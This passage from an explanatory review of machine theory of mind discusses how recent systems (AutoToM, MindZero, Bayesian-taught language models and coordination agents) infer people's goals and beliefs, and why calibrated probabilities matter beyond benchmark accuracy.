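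The Brier score is a forecast's squared error summed over all possible destinations, so a perfect forecast scores zero. HiVAE had a Brier score of 0.104 after a quarter of the walk, compared with 0.858 for ToMnet and 0.956 for a Bayesian model. But HiVAE's score was still 0.102 after 95% of the walk, when the destination should be much easier to guess.

Good early forecasts normally require information about the walkers' habits. Yet HiVAE treats all walkers alike, and its score worsened by only about 0.02 when their preferences changed. The source of its accuracy is therefore unclear, and the result needs checking before anyone relies on it. Doering and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing ties the model's three layers to actual beliefs, desires or intentions.

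A Gaussian variable does not always measure uncertainty about a particular person. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, model real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They describe each driver by a vector λ of four weights, for safety, keeping to the road, speed and acceleration. If the prior for λ has mean μ and covariance Σ, and *G* measures how the driver scored on the four, the posterior is

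*N*(μ + Σ*G*, Σ)

The driver's behaviour shifts the mean, but the spread stays the same however long the observer watches. Lu and colleagues say that the spread does not represent uncertainty about the individual driver. Such a spread suits their purpose of generating varied traffic for testing self-driving cars, but a car could not use it to decide whether it had learned enough about a driver to overtake.

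Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, come closer to a distribution over minds for real people. They used surveys of people who had lived through wildfires, including the Kincade and Marshall fires. The model represents six yes-or-no beliefs, such as "my home is in danger", and gives a probability to each of the 64 combinations:

P(*b*) ∝ exp(Σ φᵢ(*b*ᵢ) + Σ φᵢⱼ(*b*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ))

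The first sum adds up how plausible each belief is, given what the person has just learned and what they believed before. The second adds up how well each pair of beliefs fits together. A language model turns the text into numerical representations, and the system learns both sets of values from them.

The training data contain what people observed and did, but not what they believed. During training, a second network receives both the person's observations and their action, and infers which beliefs would explain the action. The main model learns to infer similar beliefs from the observations alone. With Qwen3-8B as the language model, it predicted 84% of people's intermediate actions, such as waiting or seeking information, and 92% of their final decisions about whether to evacuate. The best results among four other methods were 68% and 78%. Some of those methods were not trained on evacuees'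 behaviour, which probably explains part of the gap.

Chen and colleagues also compared the inferred beliefs with survey answers about how people saw the danger. For most of the six, the beliefs inferred by the model matched these answers better than those inferred by the other methods. This is rare evidence from outside a simulator, but people answered after the fire and may have remembered their beliefs in a way that fitted what they did.

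Before predicting actions, the model reduces its full distribution of 64 probabilities to six, one for each belief. This discards information about which beliefs occur together. Computing all the combinations is practical only up to about 15 beliefs.

### Acting with an unfamiliar partner

Several recent systems use a learned model of a partner to choose their actions, mostly in simulated cooking games. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, group training partners by how well they work together and train a specialist to cooperate with each group. A network then estimates the probabilities of a new partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion, and the system uses these estimates to choose a specialist. This worked better than training one agent to cooperate with everybody, and the advantage grew with the number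 of training partners.

Choosing one specialist still discards uncertainty about the partner before the agent acts. The system has no specialist for a partner who might belong to either of two groups, so it cannot hedge by preparing for both. Two related methods also reduce a partner to a type. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) learns a distribution over strategies and then divides them into clusters. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) adjusts its actions to the partner's cluster.

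In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) keep more of the uncertainty. Their agent can see only part of the kitchen, so it often loses sight of its partner. One set of networks predicts where the partner is now and will be later, and another predicts what it will do next and over the longer term. The agent chooses its actions using the internal state behind these predictions.

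Training on the partner's exact position would teach the location network to be too confident, so the researchers use a target that becomes less certain the longer the partner is out of sight. The target blends the exact position with all the places the partner could have reached since it was last in view, or with the whole map if the partner has been gone for long enough.

With 12 partners not used in its training, the agent scored 249 in an open kitchen, compared with 166 for the best earlier method. It scored 126 compared with 77 in a ring-shaped kitchen, and 78 compared with 62 in a hallway. The difference in the fourth kitchen (25 compared with 24) was well within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues also generated a more varied set of training partners, so the gains do not come from the predictions alone. The predictions cover the partner's position and actions but not its goals,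 so they help the agent avoid a collision more directly than they help it decide which drink to hand over.

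## Language models as observers of other minds

ToMnet and the cooking agents are reliable only with the kinds of agent they trained on. Language models have learned from a huge amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, believe and do, so they can make reasonable guesses about situations that no researcher prepared them for. If a language model is told that someone opened the fridge, looked in and closed it again, it can suggest what the person might have been looking for and estimate how likely a person would be to behave this way if each suggestion were true. These suggestions and estimates can serve as the hypothesis space and likelihoods that inverse planning needs, which researchers normally have to write by hand.

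Some researchers use a language model to produce the inputs to a Bayesian calculation and ordinary code to do the arithmetic. Others train the language model to do the whole inference, which is a form of amortised inference.

### Building a model for each question

Earlier systems that combined language models with inverse planning needed a researcher to decide which hidden variables mattered. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates this decision too. In one example, a florist named Kavya wants to make a bouquet of fresh roses and sees a batch that looks perfect. A monkey then nibbles the petals without her knowledge, and she starts arranging the same roses. The question is whether she believes they are fresh or damaged.

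AutoToM answers such questions in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the observable facts from the story and puts them in order. These are the state of the world and what the person did or said.
2. It proposes the smallest set of hidden variables that could answer the question, using only the last moment of the story. For Kavya, these are what she observes and what she believes.
3. It suggests a few possible values for each hidden variable, such as "she saw the damage" and "she didn't". The system discards any value that the known facts make very unlikely.
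4. The language model estimates each probability that the calculation needs, such as how likely Kavya is to think the roses are fresh if she didn't see the damage. Ordinary code combines these estimates into a posterior.
5. If the posterior is too uncertain, the system tries adding a goal, a belief, an observation or a nested belief, and keeps whichever addition helps most. If this isn't enough, it includes an earlier moment of the story and tries again.

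The system decides whether to continue by giving each model a score:

*U* = −*H* − 0.02*n*

Here *H* is the entropy of the posterior, measured with natural logarithms, and *n* is the number of hidden variables. The second term favours simple models, which need less computation. The system accepts an answer when *U* is at least −0.693.

The initial model of Kavya leaves out what she does next, so it gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh, and *U* is −0.733. Adding her goal and her action raises the probability to 0.97, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't knowingly use damaged roses. *U* rises to −0.195, and the system stops.

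### Stopping too soon

An even split between two answers would score exactly the threshold of −0.693 if hidden variables carried no penalty. For a question with two possible answers, the system therefore needs to be only a little more than 50% confident in one of them. With two hidden variables, a probability of 0.64 is enough.

Starting from the last moment can also make the system too confident. Suppose Ana has walked left, seen the coffee and turned right, and the question is whether she wants coffee or tea. If the language model estimates the same likelihoods as in the two-cupboard example, the turn alone gives tea a probability of 0.9. This is well above the threshold, so the system stops without using her first step, which was evidence for coffee. With both steps, the probability of tea is 0.76. The answer is "tea" either way, but a robot using the 0.9 figure would hand her the tea.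 At a probability of 0.76, that is worth 2.8 on average, while putting out both tins is worth 5.

The score also favors confident answers whether or not they are right. In another story, a chef called Kofi puts peanut butter in a soup, and an apprentice swaps it for tomato paste. AutoToM wrongly assumed that Kofi had seen the tomato paste and concluded that he very probably knew about it. Because the entropy was low, nothing prompted the system to check again. An advantage of writing out the hidden variables is that a person reading the explanation could find the mistake. After being told that nothing in the story shows Kofi seeing the paste, the system corrected its answer.

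### What the extra computation achieves

Zhang and colleagues tested AutoToM on five sets of questions about characters' beliefs and goals, using GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for all the estimates. They compared AutoToM with GPT-4o alone and with reasoning models from around the start of 2025, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. One of the five sets, MMToM-QA, contains very long descriptions of a person searching a simulated home for an object.

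| System | All five sets | MMToM-QA | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 82.4% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 74.2% | 54.0% | 79.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 73.9% | 64.7% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 63.4% | 44.0% | 68.2% |

Much of AutoToM's lead over the reasoning models comes from the MMToM-QA benchmark. Without it, the lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking shrinks from eight points to three. GPT-4o made systematic errors on MMToM-QA, answering only 32% of the questions about goals correctly, when guessing between the two options would get half of them right. AutoToM, using the same model, got 69%.

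Each question took about 27 calls to the language model and 10,000 tokens (the word fragments these models process). Considering every moment of the story from the start used 19,000 tokens and lowered accuracy to 77.9%. Extra evidence can't hurt an exact Bayesian observer on average, but a language model's likelihoods are rough, and multiplying more of them probably accumulates their errors. Using the same POMDP for every question gave 72.6% accuracy.

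AutoToM can also guide a helper. In a simulated home, one agent did chores such as setting the table while another tried to work out its goal and help. AutoToM kept a weighted set of possible goals, as a particle filter does, and a planner chose helpful actions that allowed for the uncertainty. The chores were done 27.7% faster with AutoToM, 6.8% faster when GPT-4o inferred the goals, and 6.3% faster when the helper picked goals at random. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to better estimates of uncertainty. The planner was the same in every case, so the gain must come from the inferred goals and their probabilities. But ranking the right goal first more often would also improve the help, even if the probabilities were poor.

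### Steering a large model with a small one

Training can also produce better likelihoods. The planner in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* always uses the same POMDP, and the question supplies the hypotheses. The language model mainly estimates how probable each action would be under each combination of goal and belief. The planner then adds the logarithms of these probabilities over all steps and picks the hypothesis with the highest total.

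Large models know more about the world, but small ones are much cheaper to train. The researchers therefore trained a small model on behaviour in a simulated home, measured how training changed its predictions, and applied the same change to a large model:

P(*a*) ∝ P_large(*a*) × P_trained(*a*) / P_untrained(*a*)

Suppose the large model assigns probability 0.7 to someone who wants coffee walking left, and training raised the small model's estimate from 0.6 to 0.9. Multiplying the large model's probability for each direction by the small model's probability after training, then dividing by its probability before training, gives 0.7 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.05 for left and 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.075 for right. Dividing 1.05 by the sum of the two results gives a combined estimate of 0.93 for left. The large model needs no training, but for every action the planner has to run three models: the large one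 and the small one before and after training.

This planner answered 81.3% of the MMToM-QA questions correctly, 4.6 points more than the best earlier system, while people scored 93.0%. Without any training for the task, increasing the size of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model family, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised accuracy only from 65.2% to 69.4%. AutoToM scored 83.0% on the same questions, which suggests that choosing the right variables can help about as much as training for the task. AutoToM can also be used when nobody supplies the hypotheses, which is usually the case in a real kitchen.

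### A robot that knows half the plan

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, used a language model to help a robot arm and a person build a structure together from a set of nine coloured pieces. The robot and the person each had a private drawing of how the finished structure should look from their own side. The robot started by assigning a probability of 0.25 to each of four drawings the person might have.

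For each drawing, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from 2026, predicts what a person with that drawing might do. It then rates how well these predictions match what the person has done, and the robot uses the ratings as likelihoods in Bayes' rule. The robot therefore avoids the most computationally demanding part of inverse planning, which is solving a separate planning problem for every drawing. The language model also chooses the robot's moves and interprets the person's speech, but a program with exact rules decides whether a move is physically possible by checking that the piece is free, fits in the space and has something underneath it. If a move fails these checks, the language model gets an explanation and tries again.

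Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. All five finished the structure with the full version, in an average of 5.2 steps, and with a version that didn't infer the person's drawing, in an average of 6.4. Four of them gave up in frustration with the third version, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Two such policies paired in simulation had finished every time, but they had learned to work only with each other.

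Only the comparison between the two language-model versions bears on theory of mind, and it is weak evidence. A difference of about one step among five people could easily be chance. The robot also updated its probabilities only twice per task. The average probability of the correct drawing rose after each update, but the students could also talk to the robot, so it didn't have to learn everything from their moves.

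### Five rounds of flights

In all these systems, code multiplies the probabilities. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can combine the evidence without such code. The model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated traveller. In each of five rounds, it sees three flights, recommends one and then learns which the traveller chose.

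The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A traveller has a weight for each feature, from −1 to 1, and always chooses the flight with the highest weighted total. For example, someone with a weight of −1 for price and −0.5 for stops dislikes both but cares more about price. There are 624 possible travellers.

There are few enough possible travellers, 624, for exact inference. The researchers' Bayesian assistant starts by treating them all as equally probable. Travellers never make mistakes, so each choice rules out everyone who would have chosen differently. The table shows how often several observers correctly predicted the traveller's choice among new sets of flights, where guessing would be right a third of the time. The human observers were volunteers who played the assistant for 48 of the travellers.

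| Observer | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini (2025) | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 9B (2024) | 37% | 37% |

Most of the models learned almost nothing after the first round. Asking them to reason step by step or extending the task to 30 rounds didn't help much. People improved more than most of the models but still fell far short of the Bayesian assistant. All the models in the table are now old, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how newer models trained to reason would do.

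### Why uncertain guesses teach better

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on two sets of example conversations. In the first, the assistant always recommended the flight that the traveller went on to choose. In the second, the recommendations came from the Bayesian assistant, which is often wrong in the early rounds. The models learned better from the Bayesian assistant's recommendations than from the ones that were always correct.

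| Model | Trained on true choices | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53% | 68% |

These figures are for the final round. Before training, all three models scored 37% or 38%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that imitating the guesses teaches a model to stay uncertain and to update. They tested and rejected two other explanations.

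The kitchen example shows why this might work. If 100 people walk to the left cupboard, and 74 want coffee and 26 want tea, a student model trained on the truth gets the same evidence 100 times, with the answer "coffee" 74 times and "tea" 26 times. The "tea" answers look like noise because nothing in the evidence distinguishes the tea drinkers from the coffee drinkers. If the student trains on a Bayesian observer's best guess instead, the answer is "coffee" every time, so it can learn the rule from far fewer examples.

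With unlimited data, a student trained on the true answers should reach the same best guess as one trained on the teacher's best guesses. It would also learn to give coffee a probability of 0.74, for the same reason that ToMnet's training leads to Bayes' rule. A student trained only on the best guesses should instead learn to say "coffee" with near certainty, because its teacher always said "coffee". The guesses may therefore be better for teaching a model what to recommend but worse for teaching it how sure to be.

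The training carried over to other tasks. Gemma 2 9B hadn't trained on hotel recommendations, but its accuracy on them was 37% with no training, 53% after training on true flight choices and 66% after training on Bayesian guesses. In a shopping task with real product descriptions, the corresponding figures were 54%, 61% and 73%. An exact Bayesian assistant would be hard to write for the shopping task because there are too many possible preferences, so this kind of transfer is the method's main practical attraction.

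Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on the choices of 500 real people. The models and the Bayesian assistant all did worse than they had with simulated travellers, because people's choices often contradicted their stated preferences. But the models trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses did better than the assistant. The assistant assumed that travellers never make mistakes and that a taste for expensive flights is as common as a taste for cheap ones. These assumptions hold for the simulated travellers but not for people, so the assistant's model was misspecified, and the result doesn't show that exact inference is a bad idea. A softmax choice rule and a more realistic prior might have let it match the trained models.

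### Looking inside the trained model

A model can recommend the same flights as a Bayesian observer without representing any probabilities. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the internal workings of the models Qiu's team trained, focusing on Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant's choice 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on true choices.

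Its mistakes were also more sensible. When it chose differently from the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice, compared with 48% and 26% for the other version. Both versions made more mistakes when the flights were nearly tied.

Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover the Bayesian assistant's probabilities for each of the traveller's preferences. Recovery became possible in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 25 of 42. They compared the recovered probabilities with the assistant's beliefs before the last choice using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The lowest divergence was 0.25 for the version trained on guesses and 0.40 for the other.

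A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also tested whether changing the model's internal activity changed its recommendations. They averaged the activity from 500 conversations with travellers who had, for example, a strong preference for low prices, and blended this average into other conversations. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should under Bayes' rule and stayed the same otherwise. With both cases weighted equally, the version trained on guesses responded correctly 77% of the time, while the other version scored 52%, which was close to chance. Blending in random activity had almost no effect on the recommendations.

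These results support only a partial causal role for the beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to change the activity in eight layers and at 33 positions in the text, because changing one layer at one position had no effect. In the upper layers, the probes could still recover the beliefs, but altering the beliefs there no longer affected the recommendation. Unlike the Bayesian assistant, the model also doesn't seem to keep a posterior and revise it after each round. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers blocked the flow of information so that the model could only update round by round, and only to 68% when it could only gather the evidence from all the rounds at once.

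The researchers also measured how well the models used their beliefs, separately from how good those beliefs were. They took the beliefs that the probes had recovered and calculated the best flight from them with the expected-utility formula. For the version trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant only from 84% to 86%, so the model was already making nearly full use of what the probes could find. For the version trained on true choices, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that version had learned more about travellers than it used in its recommendations.

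### How sure is too sure?

Both trained models were more decisive than the Bayesian assistant. Tsvilodub and colleagues turned the assistant's expected utilities into choice probabilities with the softmax rule, and had to raise β from 1 to 4 to bring these probabilities closer to the models'. If one flight's expected utility is 0.5 higher than another's, the odds of choosing it over the other are 1.6 to one when β is 1 and 7.4 to one when β is 4.

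The comparison can't establish that this is overconfidence. The simulated travellers always take their best flight rather than following a softmax rule, so a β of 1 isn't the correct answer either. A model that gives a flight a probability of 0.9 is overconfident only if travellers choose such flights less than 90% of the time. Training on single best guesses could well make a model overconfident in this sense, for the reason given above, but testing that would mean counting the travellers' choices.

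The flight task is also a weak test of whether a model's uncertainty is accurate. A flight's utility is linear in the traveller's weights, so the best recommendation depends only on the mean of each weight. The assistant has to track more than the means to update correctly, but it never uses its uncertainty to choose which flight to recommend. It can't ask a question or hedge, and all wrong recommendations count the same.

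### Learning from behaviour alone

Every method of training so far needs a teacher that knows either the right answer or the right posterior. In a real home, nobody can supply these. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a language model using only what people did. The model watches someone's actions and lists several hypotheses about their goal, *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, with probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on. Its reward is

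*R* = Σ *q*ᵢ [log P(actions | *m*ᵢ) + log P(*m*ᵢ)] − Σ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

A planner or another language model estimates the likelihood, P(actions | *m*ᵢ). The prior, P(*m*ᵢ), can also come from a language model, or it can be the same for every goal. The last term is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several hypotheses.

This reward is highest when the probabilities equal the posterior. After Ana's first step to the left, prior times likelihood is 0.37 for coffee and 0.13 for tea, so the posterior for coffee is 0.74.

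| Probability given to coffee | Reward | Reward without the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.82 | −1.52 |
| 0.74 | −0.69 | −1.27 |
| 1.00 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

With the entropy term, the best probability to give coffee is 0.74. Without it, the model would learn to give a point estimate, because certainty about coffee would score highest. The formula assumes that the hypotheses are all different, so listing coffee twice in different words, with 0.5 on each, would raise the score to −0.30. The accuracy of the probabilities also depends on the likelihoods and the prior. If a language model supplies both, MindZero learns a posterior based on that model's assumptions about people.

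The prior also matters because fetching a plate makes sense both for the goal "put a plate on the table" and for the goal "put everything in the kitchen on the table". Without a prior, the model could earn a high reward by listing every object in sight.

Zhang and colleagues tested MindZero in the same kind of simulated home used to test AutoToM, with a planner that uses the probabilities to decide how to help. They left AutoToM out of this test because it was too slow to help in real time. The table shows how much faster the chores got done. Qwen3-4B is a small model from 2025, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash came out at the end of that year.

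| How the helper inferred the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with MindZero | 19.1% |
| The same, but without the prior | 17.0% |
| The same, but with only one hypothesis | 10.3% |
| The same, but without the entropy term | 5.2% |

Training made a small model about as helpful as a much larger one without adding to the computation per task. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had to answer without extended reasoning because it would have taken too long. In a simpler grid world, neither saved any time, because their guesses about the goal kept changing, which made the helper turn round repeatedly before it could pick anything up. MindZero saved about 24% in the same grid world.

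The last rows of the table are among the more direct evidence that keeping a distribution over goals leads to better actions. Cutting the list to a single hypothesis nearly halved the benefit, and removing the entropy term, which should make the model too certain, reduced it even more. The comparison is imperfect because each version was trained separately and may have differed in other ways. The method also worked poorly with a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, which needed extra training before it could produce answers in the right format. MindZero then gave a speedup of only 4.3%.

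Twelve people then did four household tasks in the simulator with different helpers. The MindZero helper made them 19.7% faster, the Gemini 3 Flash helper 23.4%, and the untrained Qwen3-4B helper 2.6%. The difference between MindZero and Gemini 3 Flash was well within the margin of error.

### What a benchmark score measures

In one MMToM-QA question, Mary walks to a cabinet that contains a bag of chips, opens the cabinet and closes it again. The question is whether she is more likely to be looking for the chips or for something else. An observer that gives "something else" a probability of 0.51 gets the same mark as one that gives it 0.99, because only the top answer counts. The same is true of most of the scores above, including the accuracy on flights.

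A robot in Ana's kitchen needs accurate probabilities as well as the most likely answer. Suppose that two observers both predict "coffee" whenever someone walks left, and that both are right 74% of the time, so their benchmark scores are identical. One gives coffee a probability of 0.74 and the other 0.99. A robot that relies on the first puts out both tins and gets 5. A robot that relies on the second hands over the coffee because it calculates an expected value of 9.7, but it gets 2.2 on average.

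These observers differ in calibration. An observer is well calibrated if events it assigns a probability of 0.74 turn out to be true 74% of the time. To measure this, a researcher has to collect many predictions, group them by stated probability and count how many in each group were right. The Brier score also detects the difference, averaging 0.38 for the observer that assigns 0.74 and 0.51 for the one that assigns 0.99. Calibration isn't enough by itself. In a kitchen where half the people want coffee, an observer that always assigned 0.5 would be well calibrated but would never learn anything about Ana.

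Zhang and colleagues compared AutoToM's probabilities with how confident people were in the food-truck study. The table shows the correlations.

| Model | What the agent wants | What the agent believes |
|---|---|---|
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.30 | 0.04 |

AutoToM comes close to the hand-written model of Baker and colleagues, which scored 0.91 and 0.78, without having been designed for food trucks. But like all the food-truck results, these figures measure how closely the probabilities match people's judgments, not how accurate they are, and people's confidence may be badly calibrated. Correlation also ignores scale. If an observer assigned probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to events with true frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the correlation would be perfect, but the first estimate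 would be badly wrong.

The probes of Tsvilodub and colleagues come closer to a test of calibration. The Bayesian assistant's posterior is perfectly calibrated for the simulated travellers, so the distance between it and the model's beliefs measures how far those beliefs are from the right probabilities. But the comparison uses beliefs that the researchers extracted from inside the network. A planner normally has only the model's output, and relying on that would require knowing whether the stated probabilities were equally good. Qiu and colleagues found that stated beliefs can be informative: asking their models to rate a traveller's preferences from 1 to 5 and calculating the best flight from the ratings generally worked better than asking for a recommendation. But a single rating doesn't show the model's confidence. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated estimates among the improvements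 their robot still needs, along with asking for clarification when its confidence is low.

A calibration test needs cases where somebody knows the true mental state. Google Research's *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants*, from November 2026, describes a way to create them. Several simulated agents interact, and one of them has a hidden motive. Another agent plays the user, who afterwards tells an AI assistant what happened and asks for help working out the motive. The designers assigned the motive, so they can check the assistant's answer.

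Inferring a person's goals is harder for an assistant that has only a user's account of the scene than for one that watches it. Suppose Ben tells an assistant that Ana walked to the left cupboard, and that Ben gets such details wrong 20% of the time. His report raises the probability that she wants coffee to 0.64, compared with 0.74 if the assistant had seen her go there. If Ben is convinced that Ana never drinks tea, he may also be more likely to remember her going left. The assistant then has to infer what Ben believes before it can decide how much his account reveals about Ana.

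The same set-up could test calibration as well as accuracy. An assistant could give a probability for each possible motive, and the designers could check over thousands of simulated conversations whether motives given a probability of 0.7 were correct about 70% of the time. The test would cover only simulated people, whose behaviour may be easier for a language model to interpret than a real colleague's.
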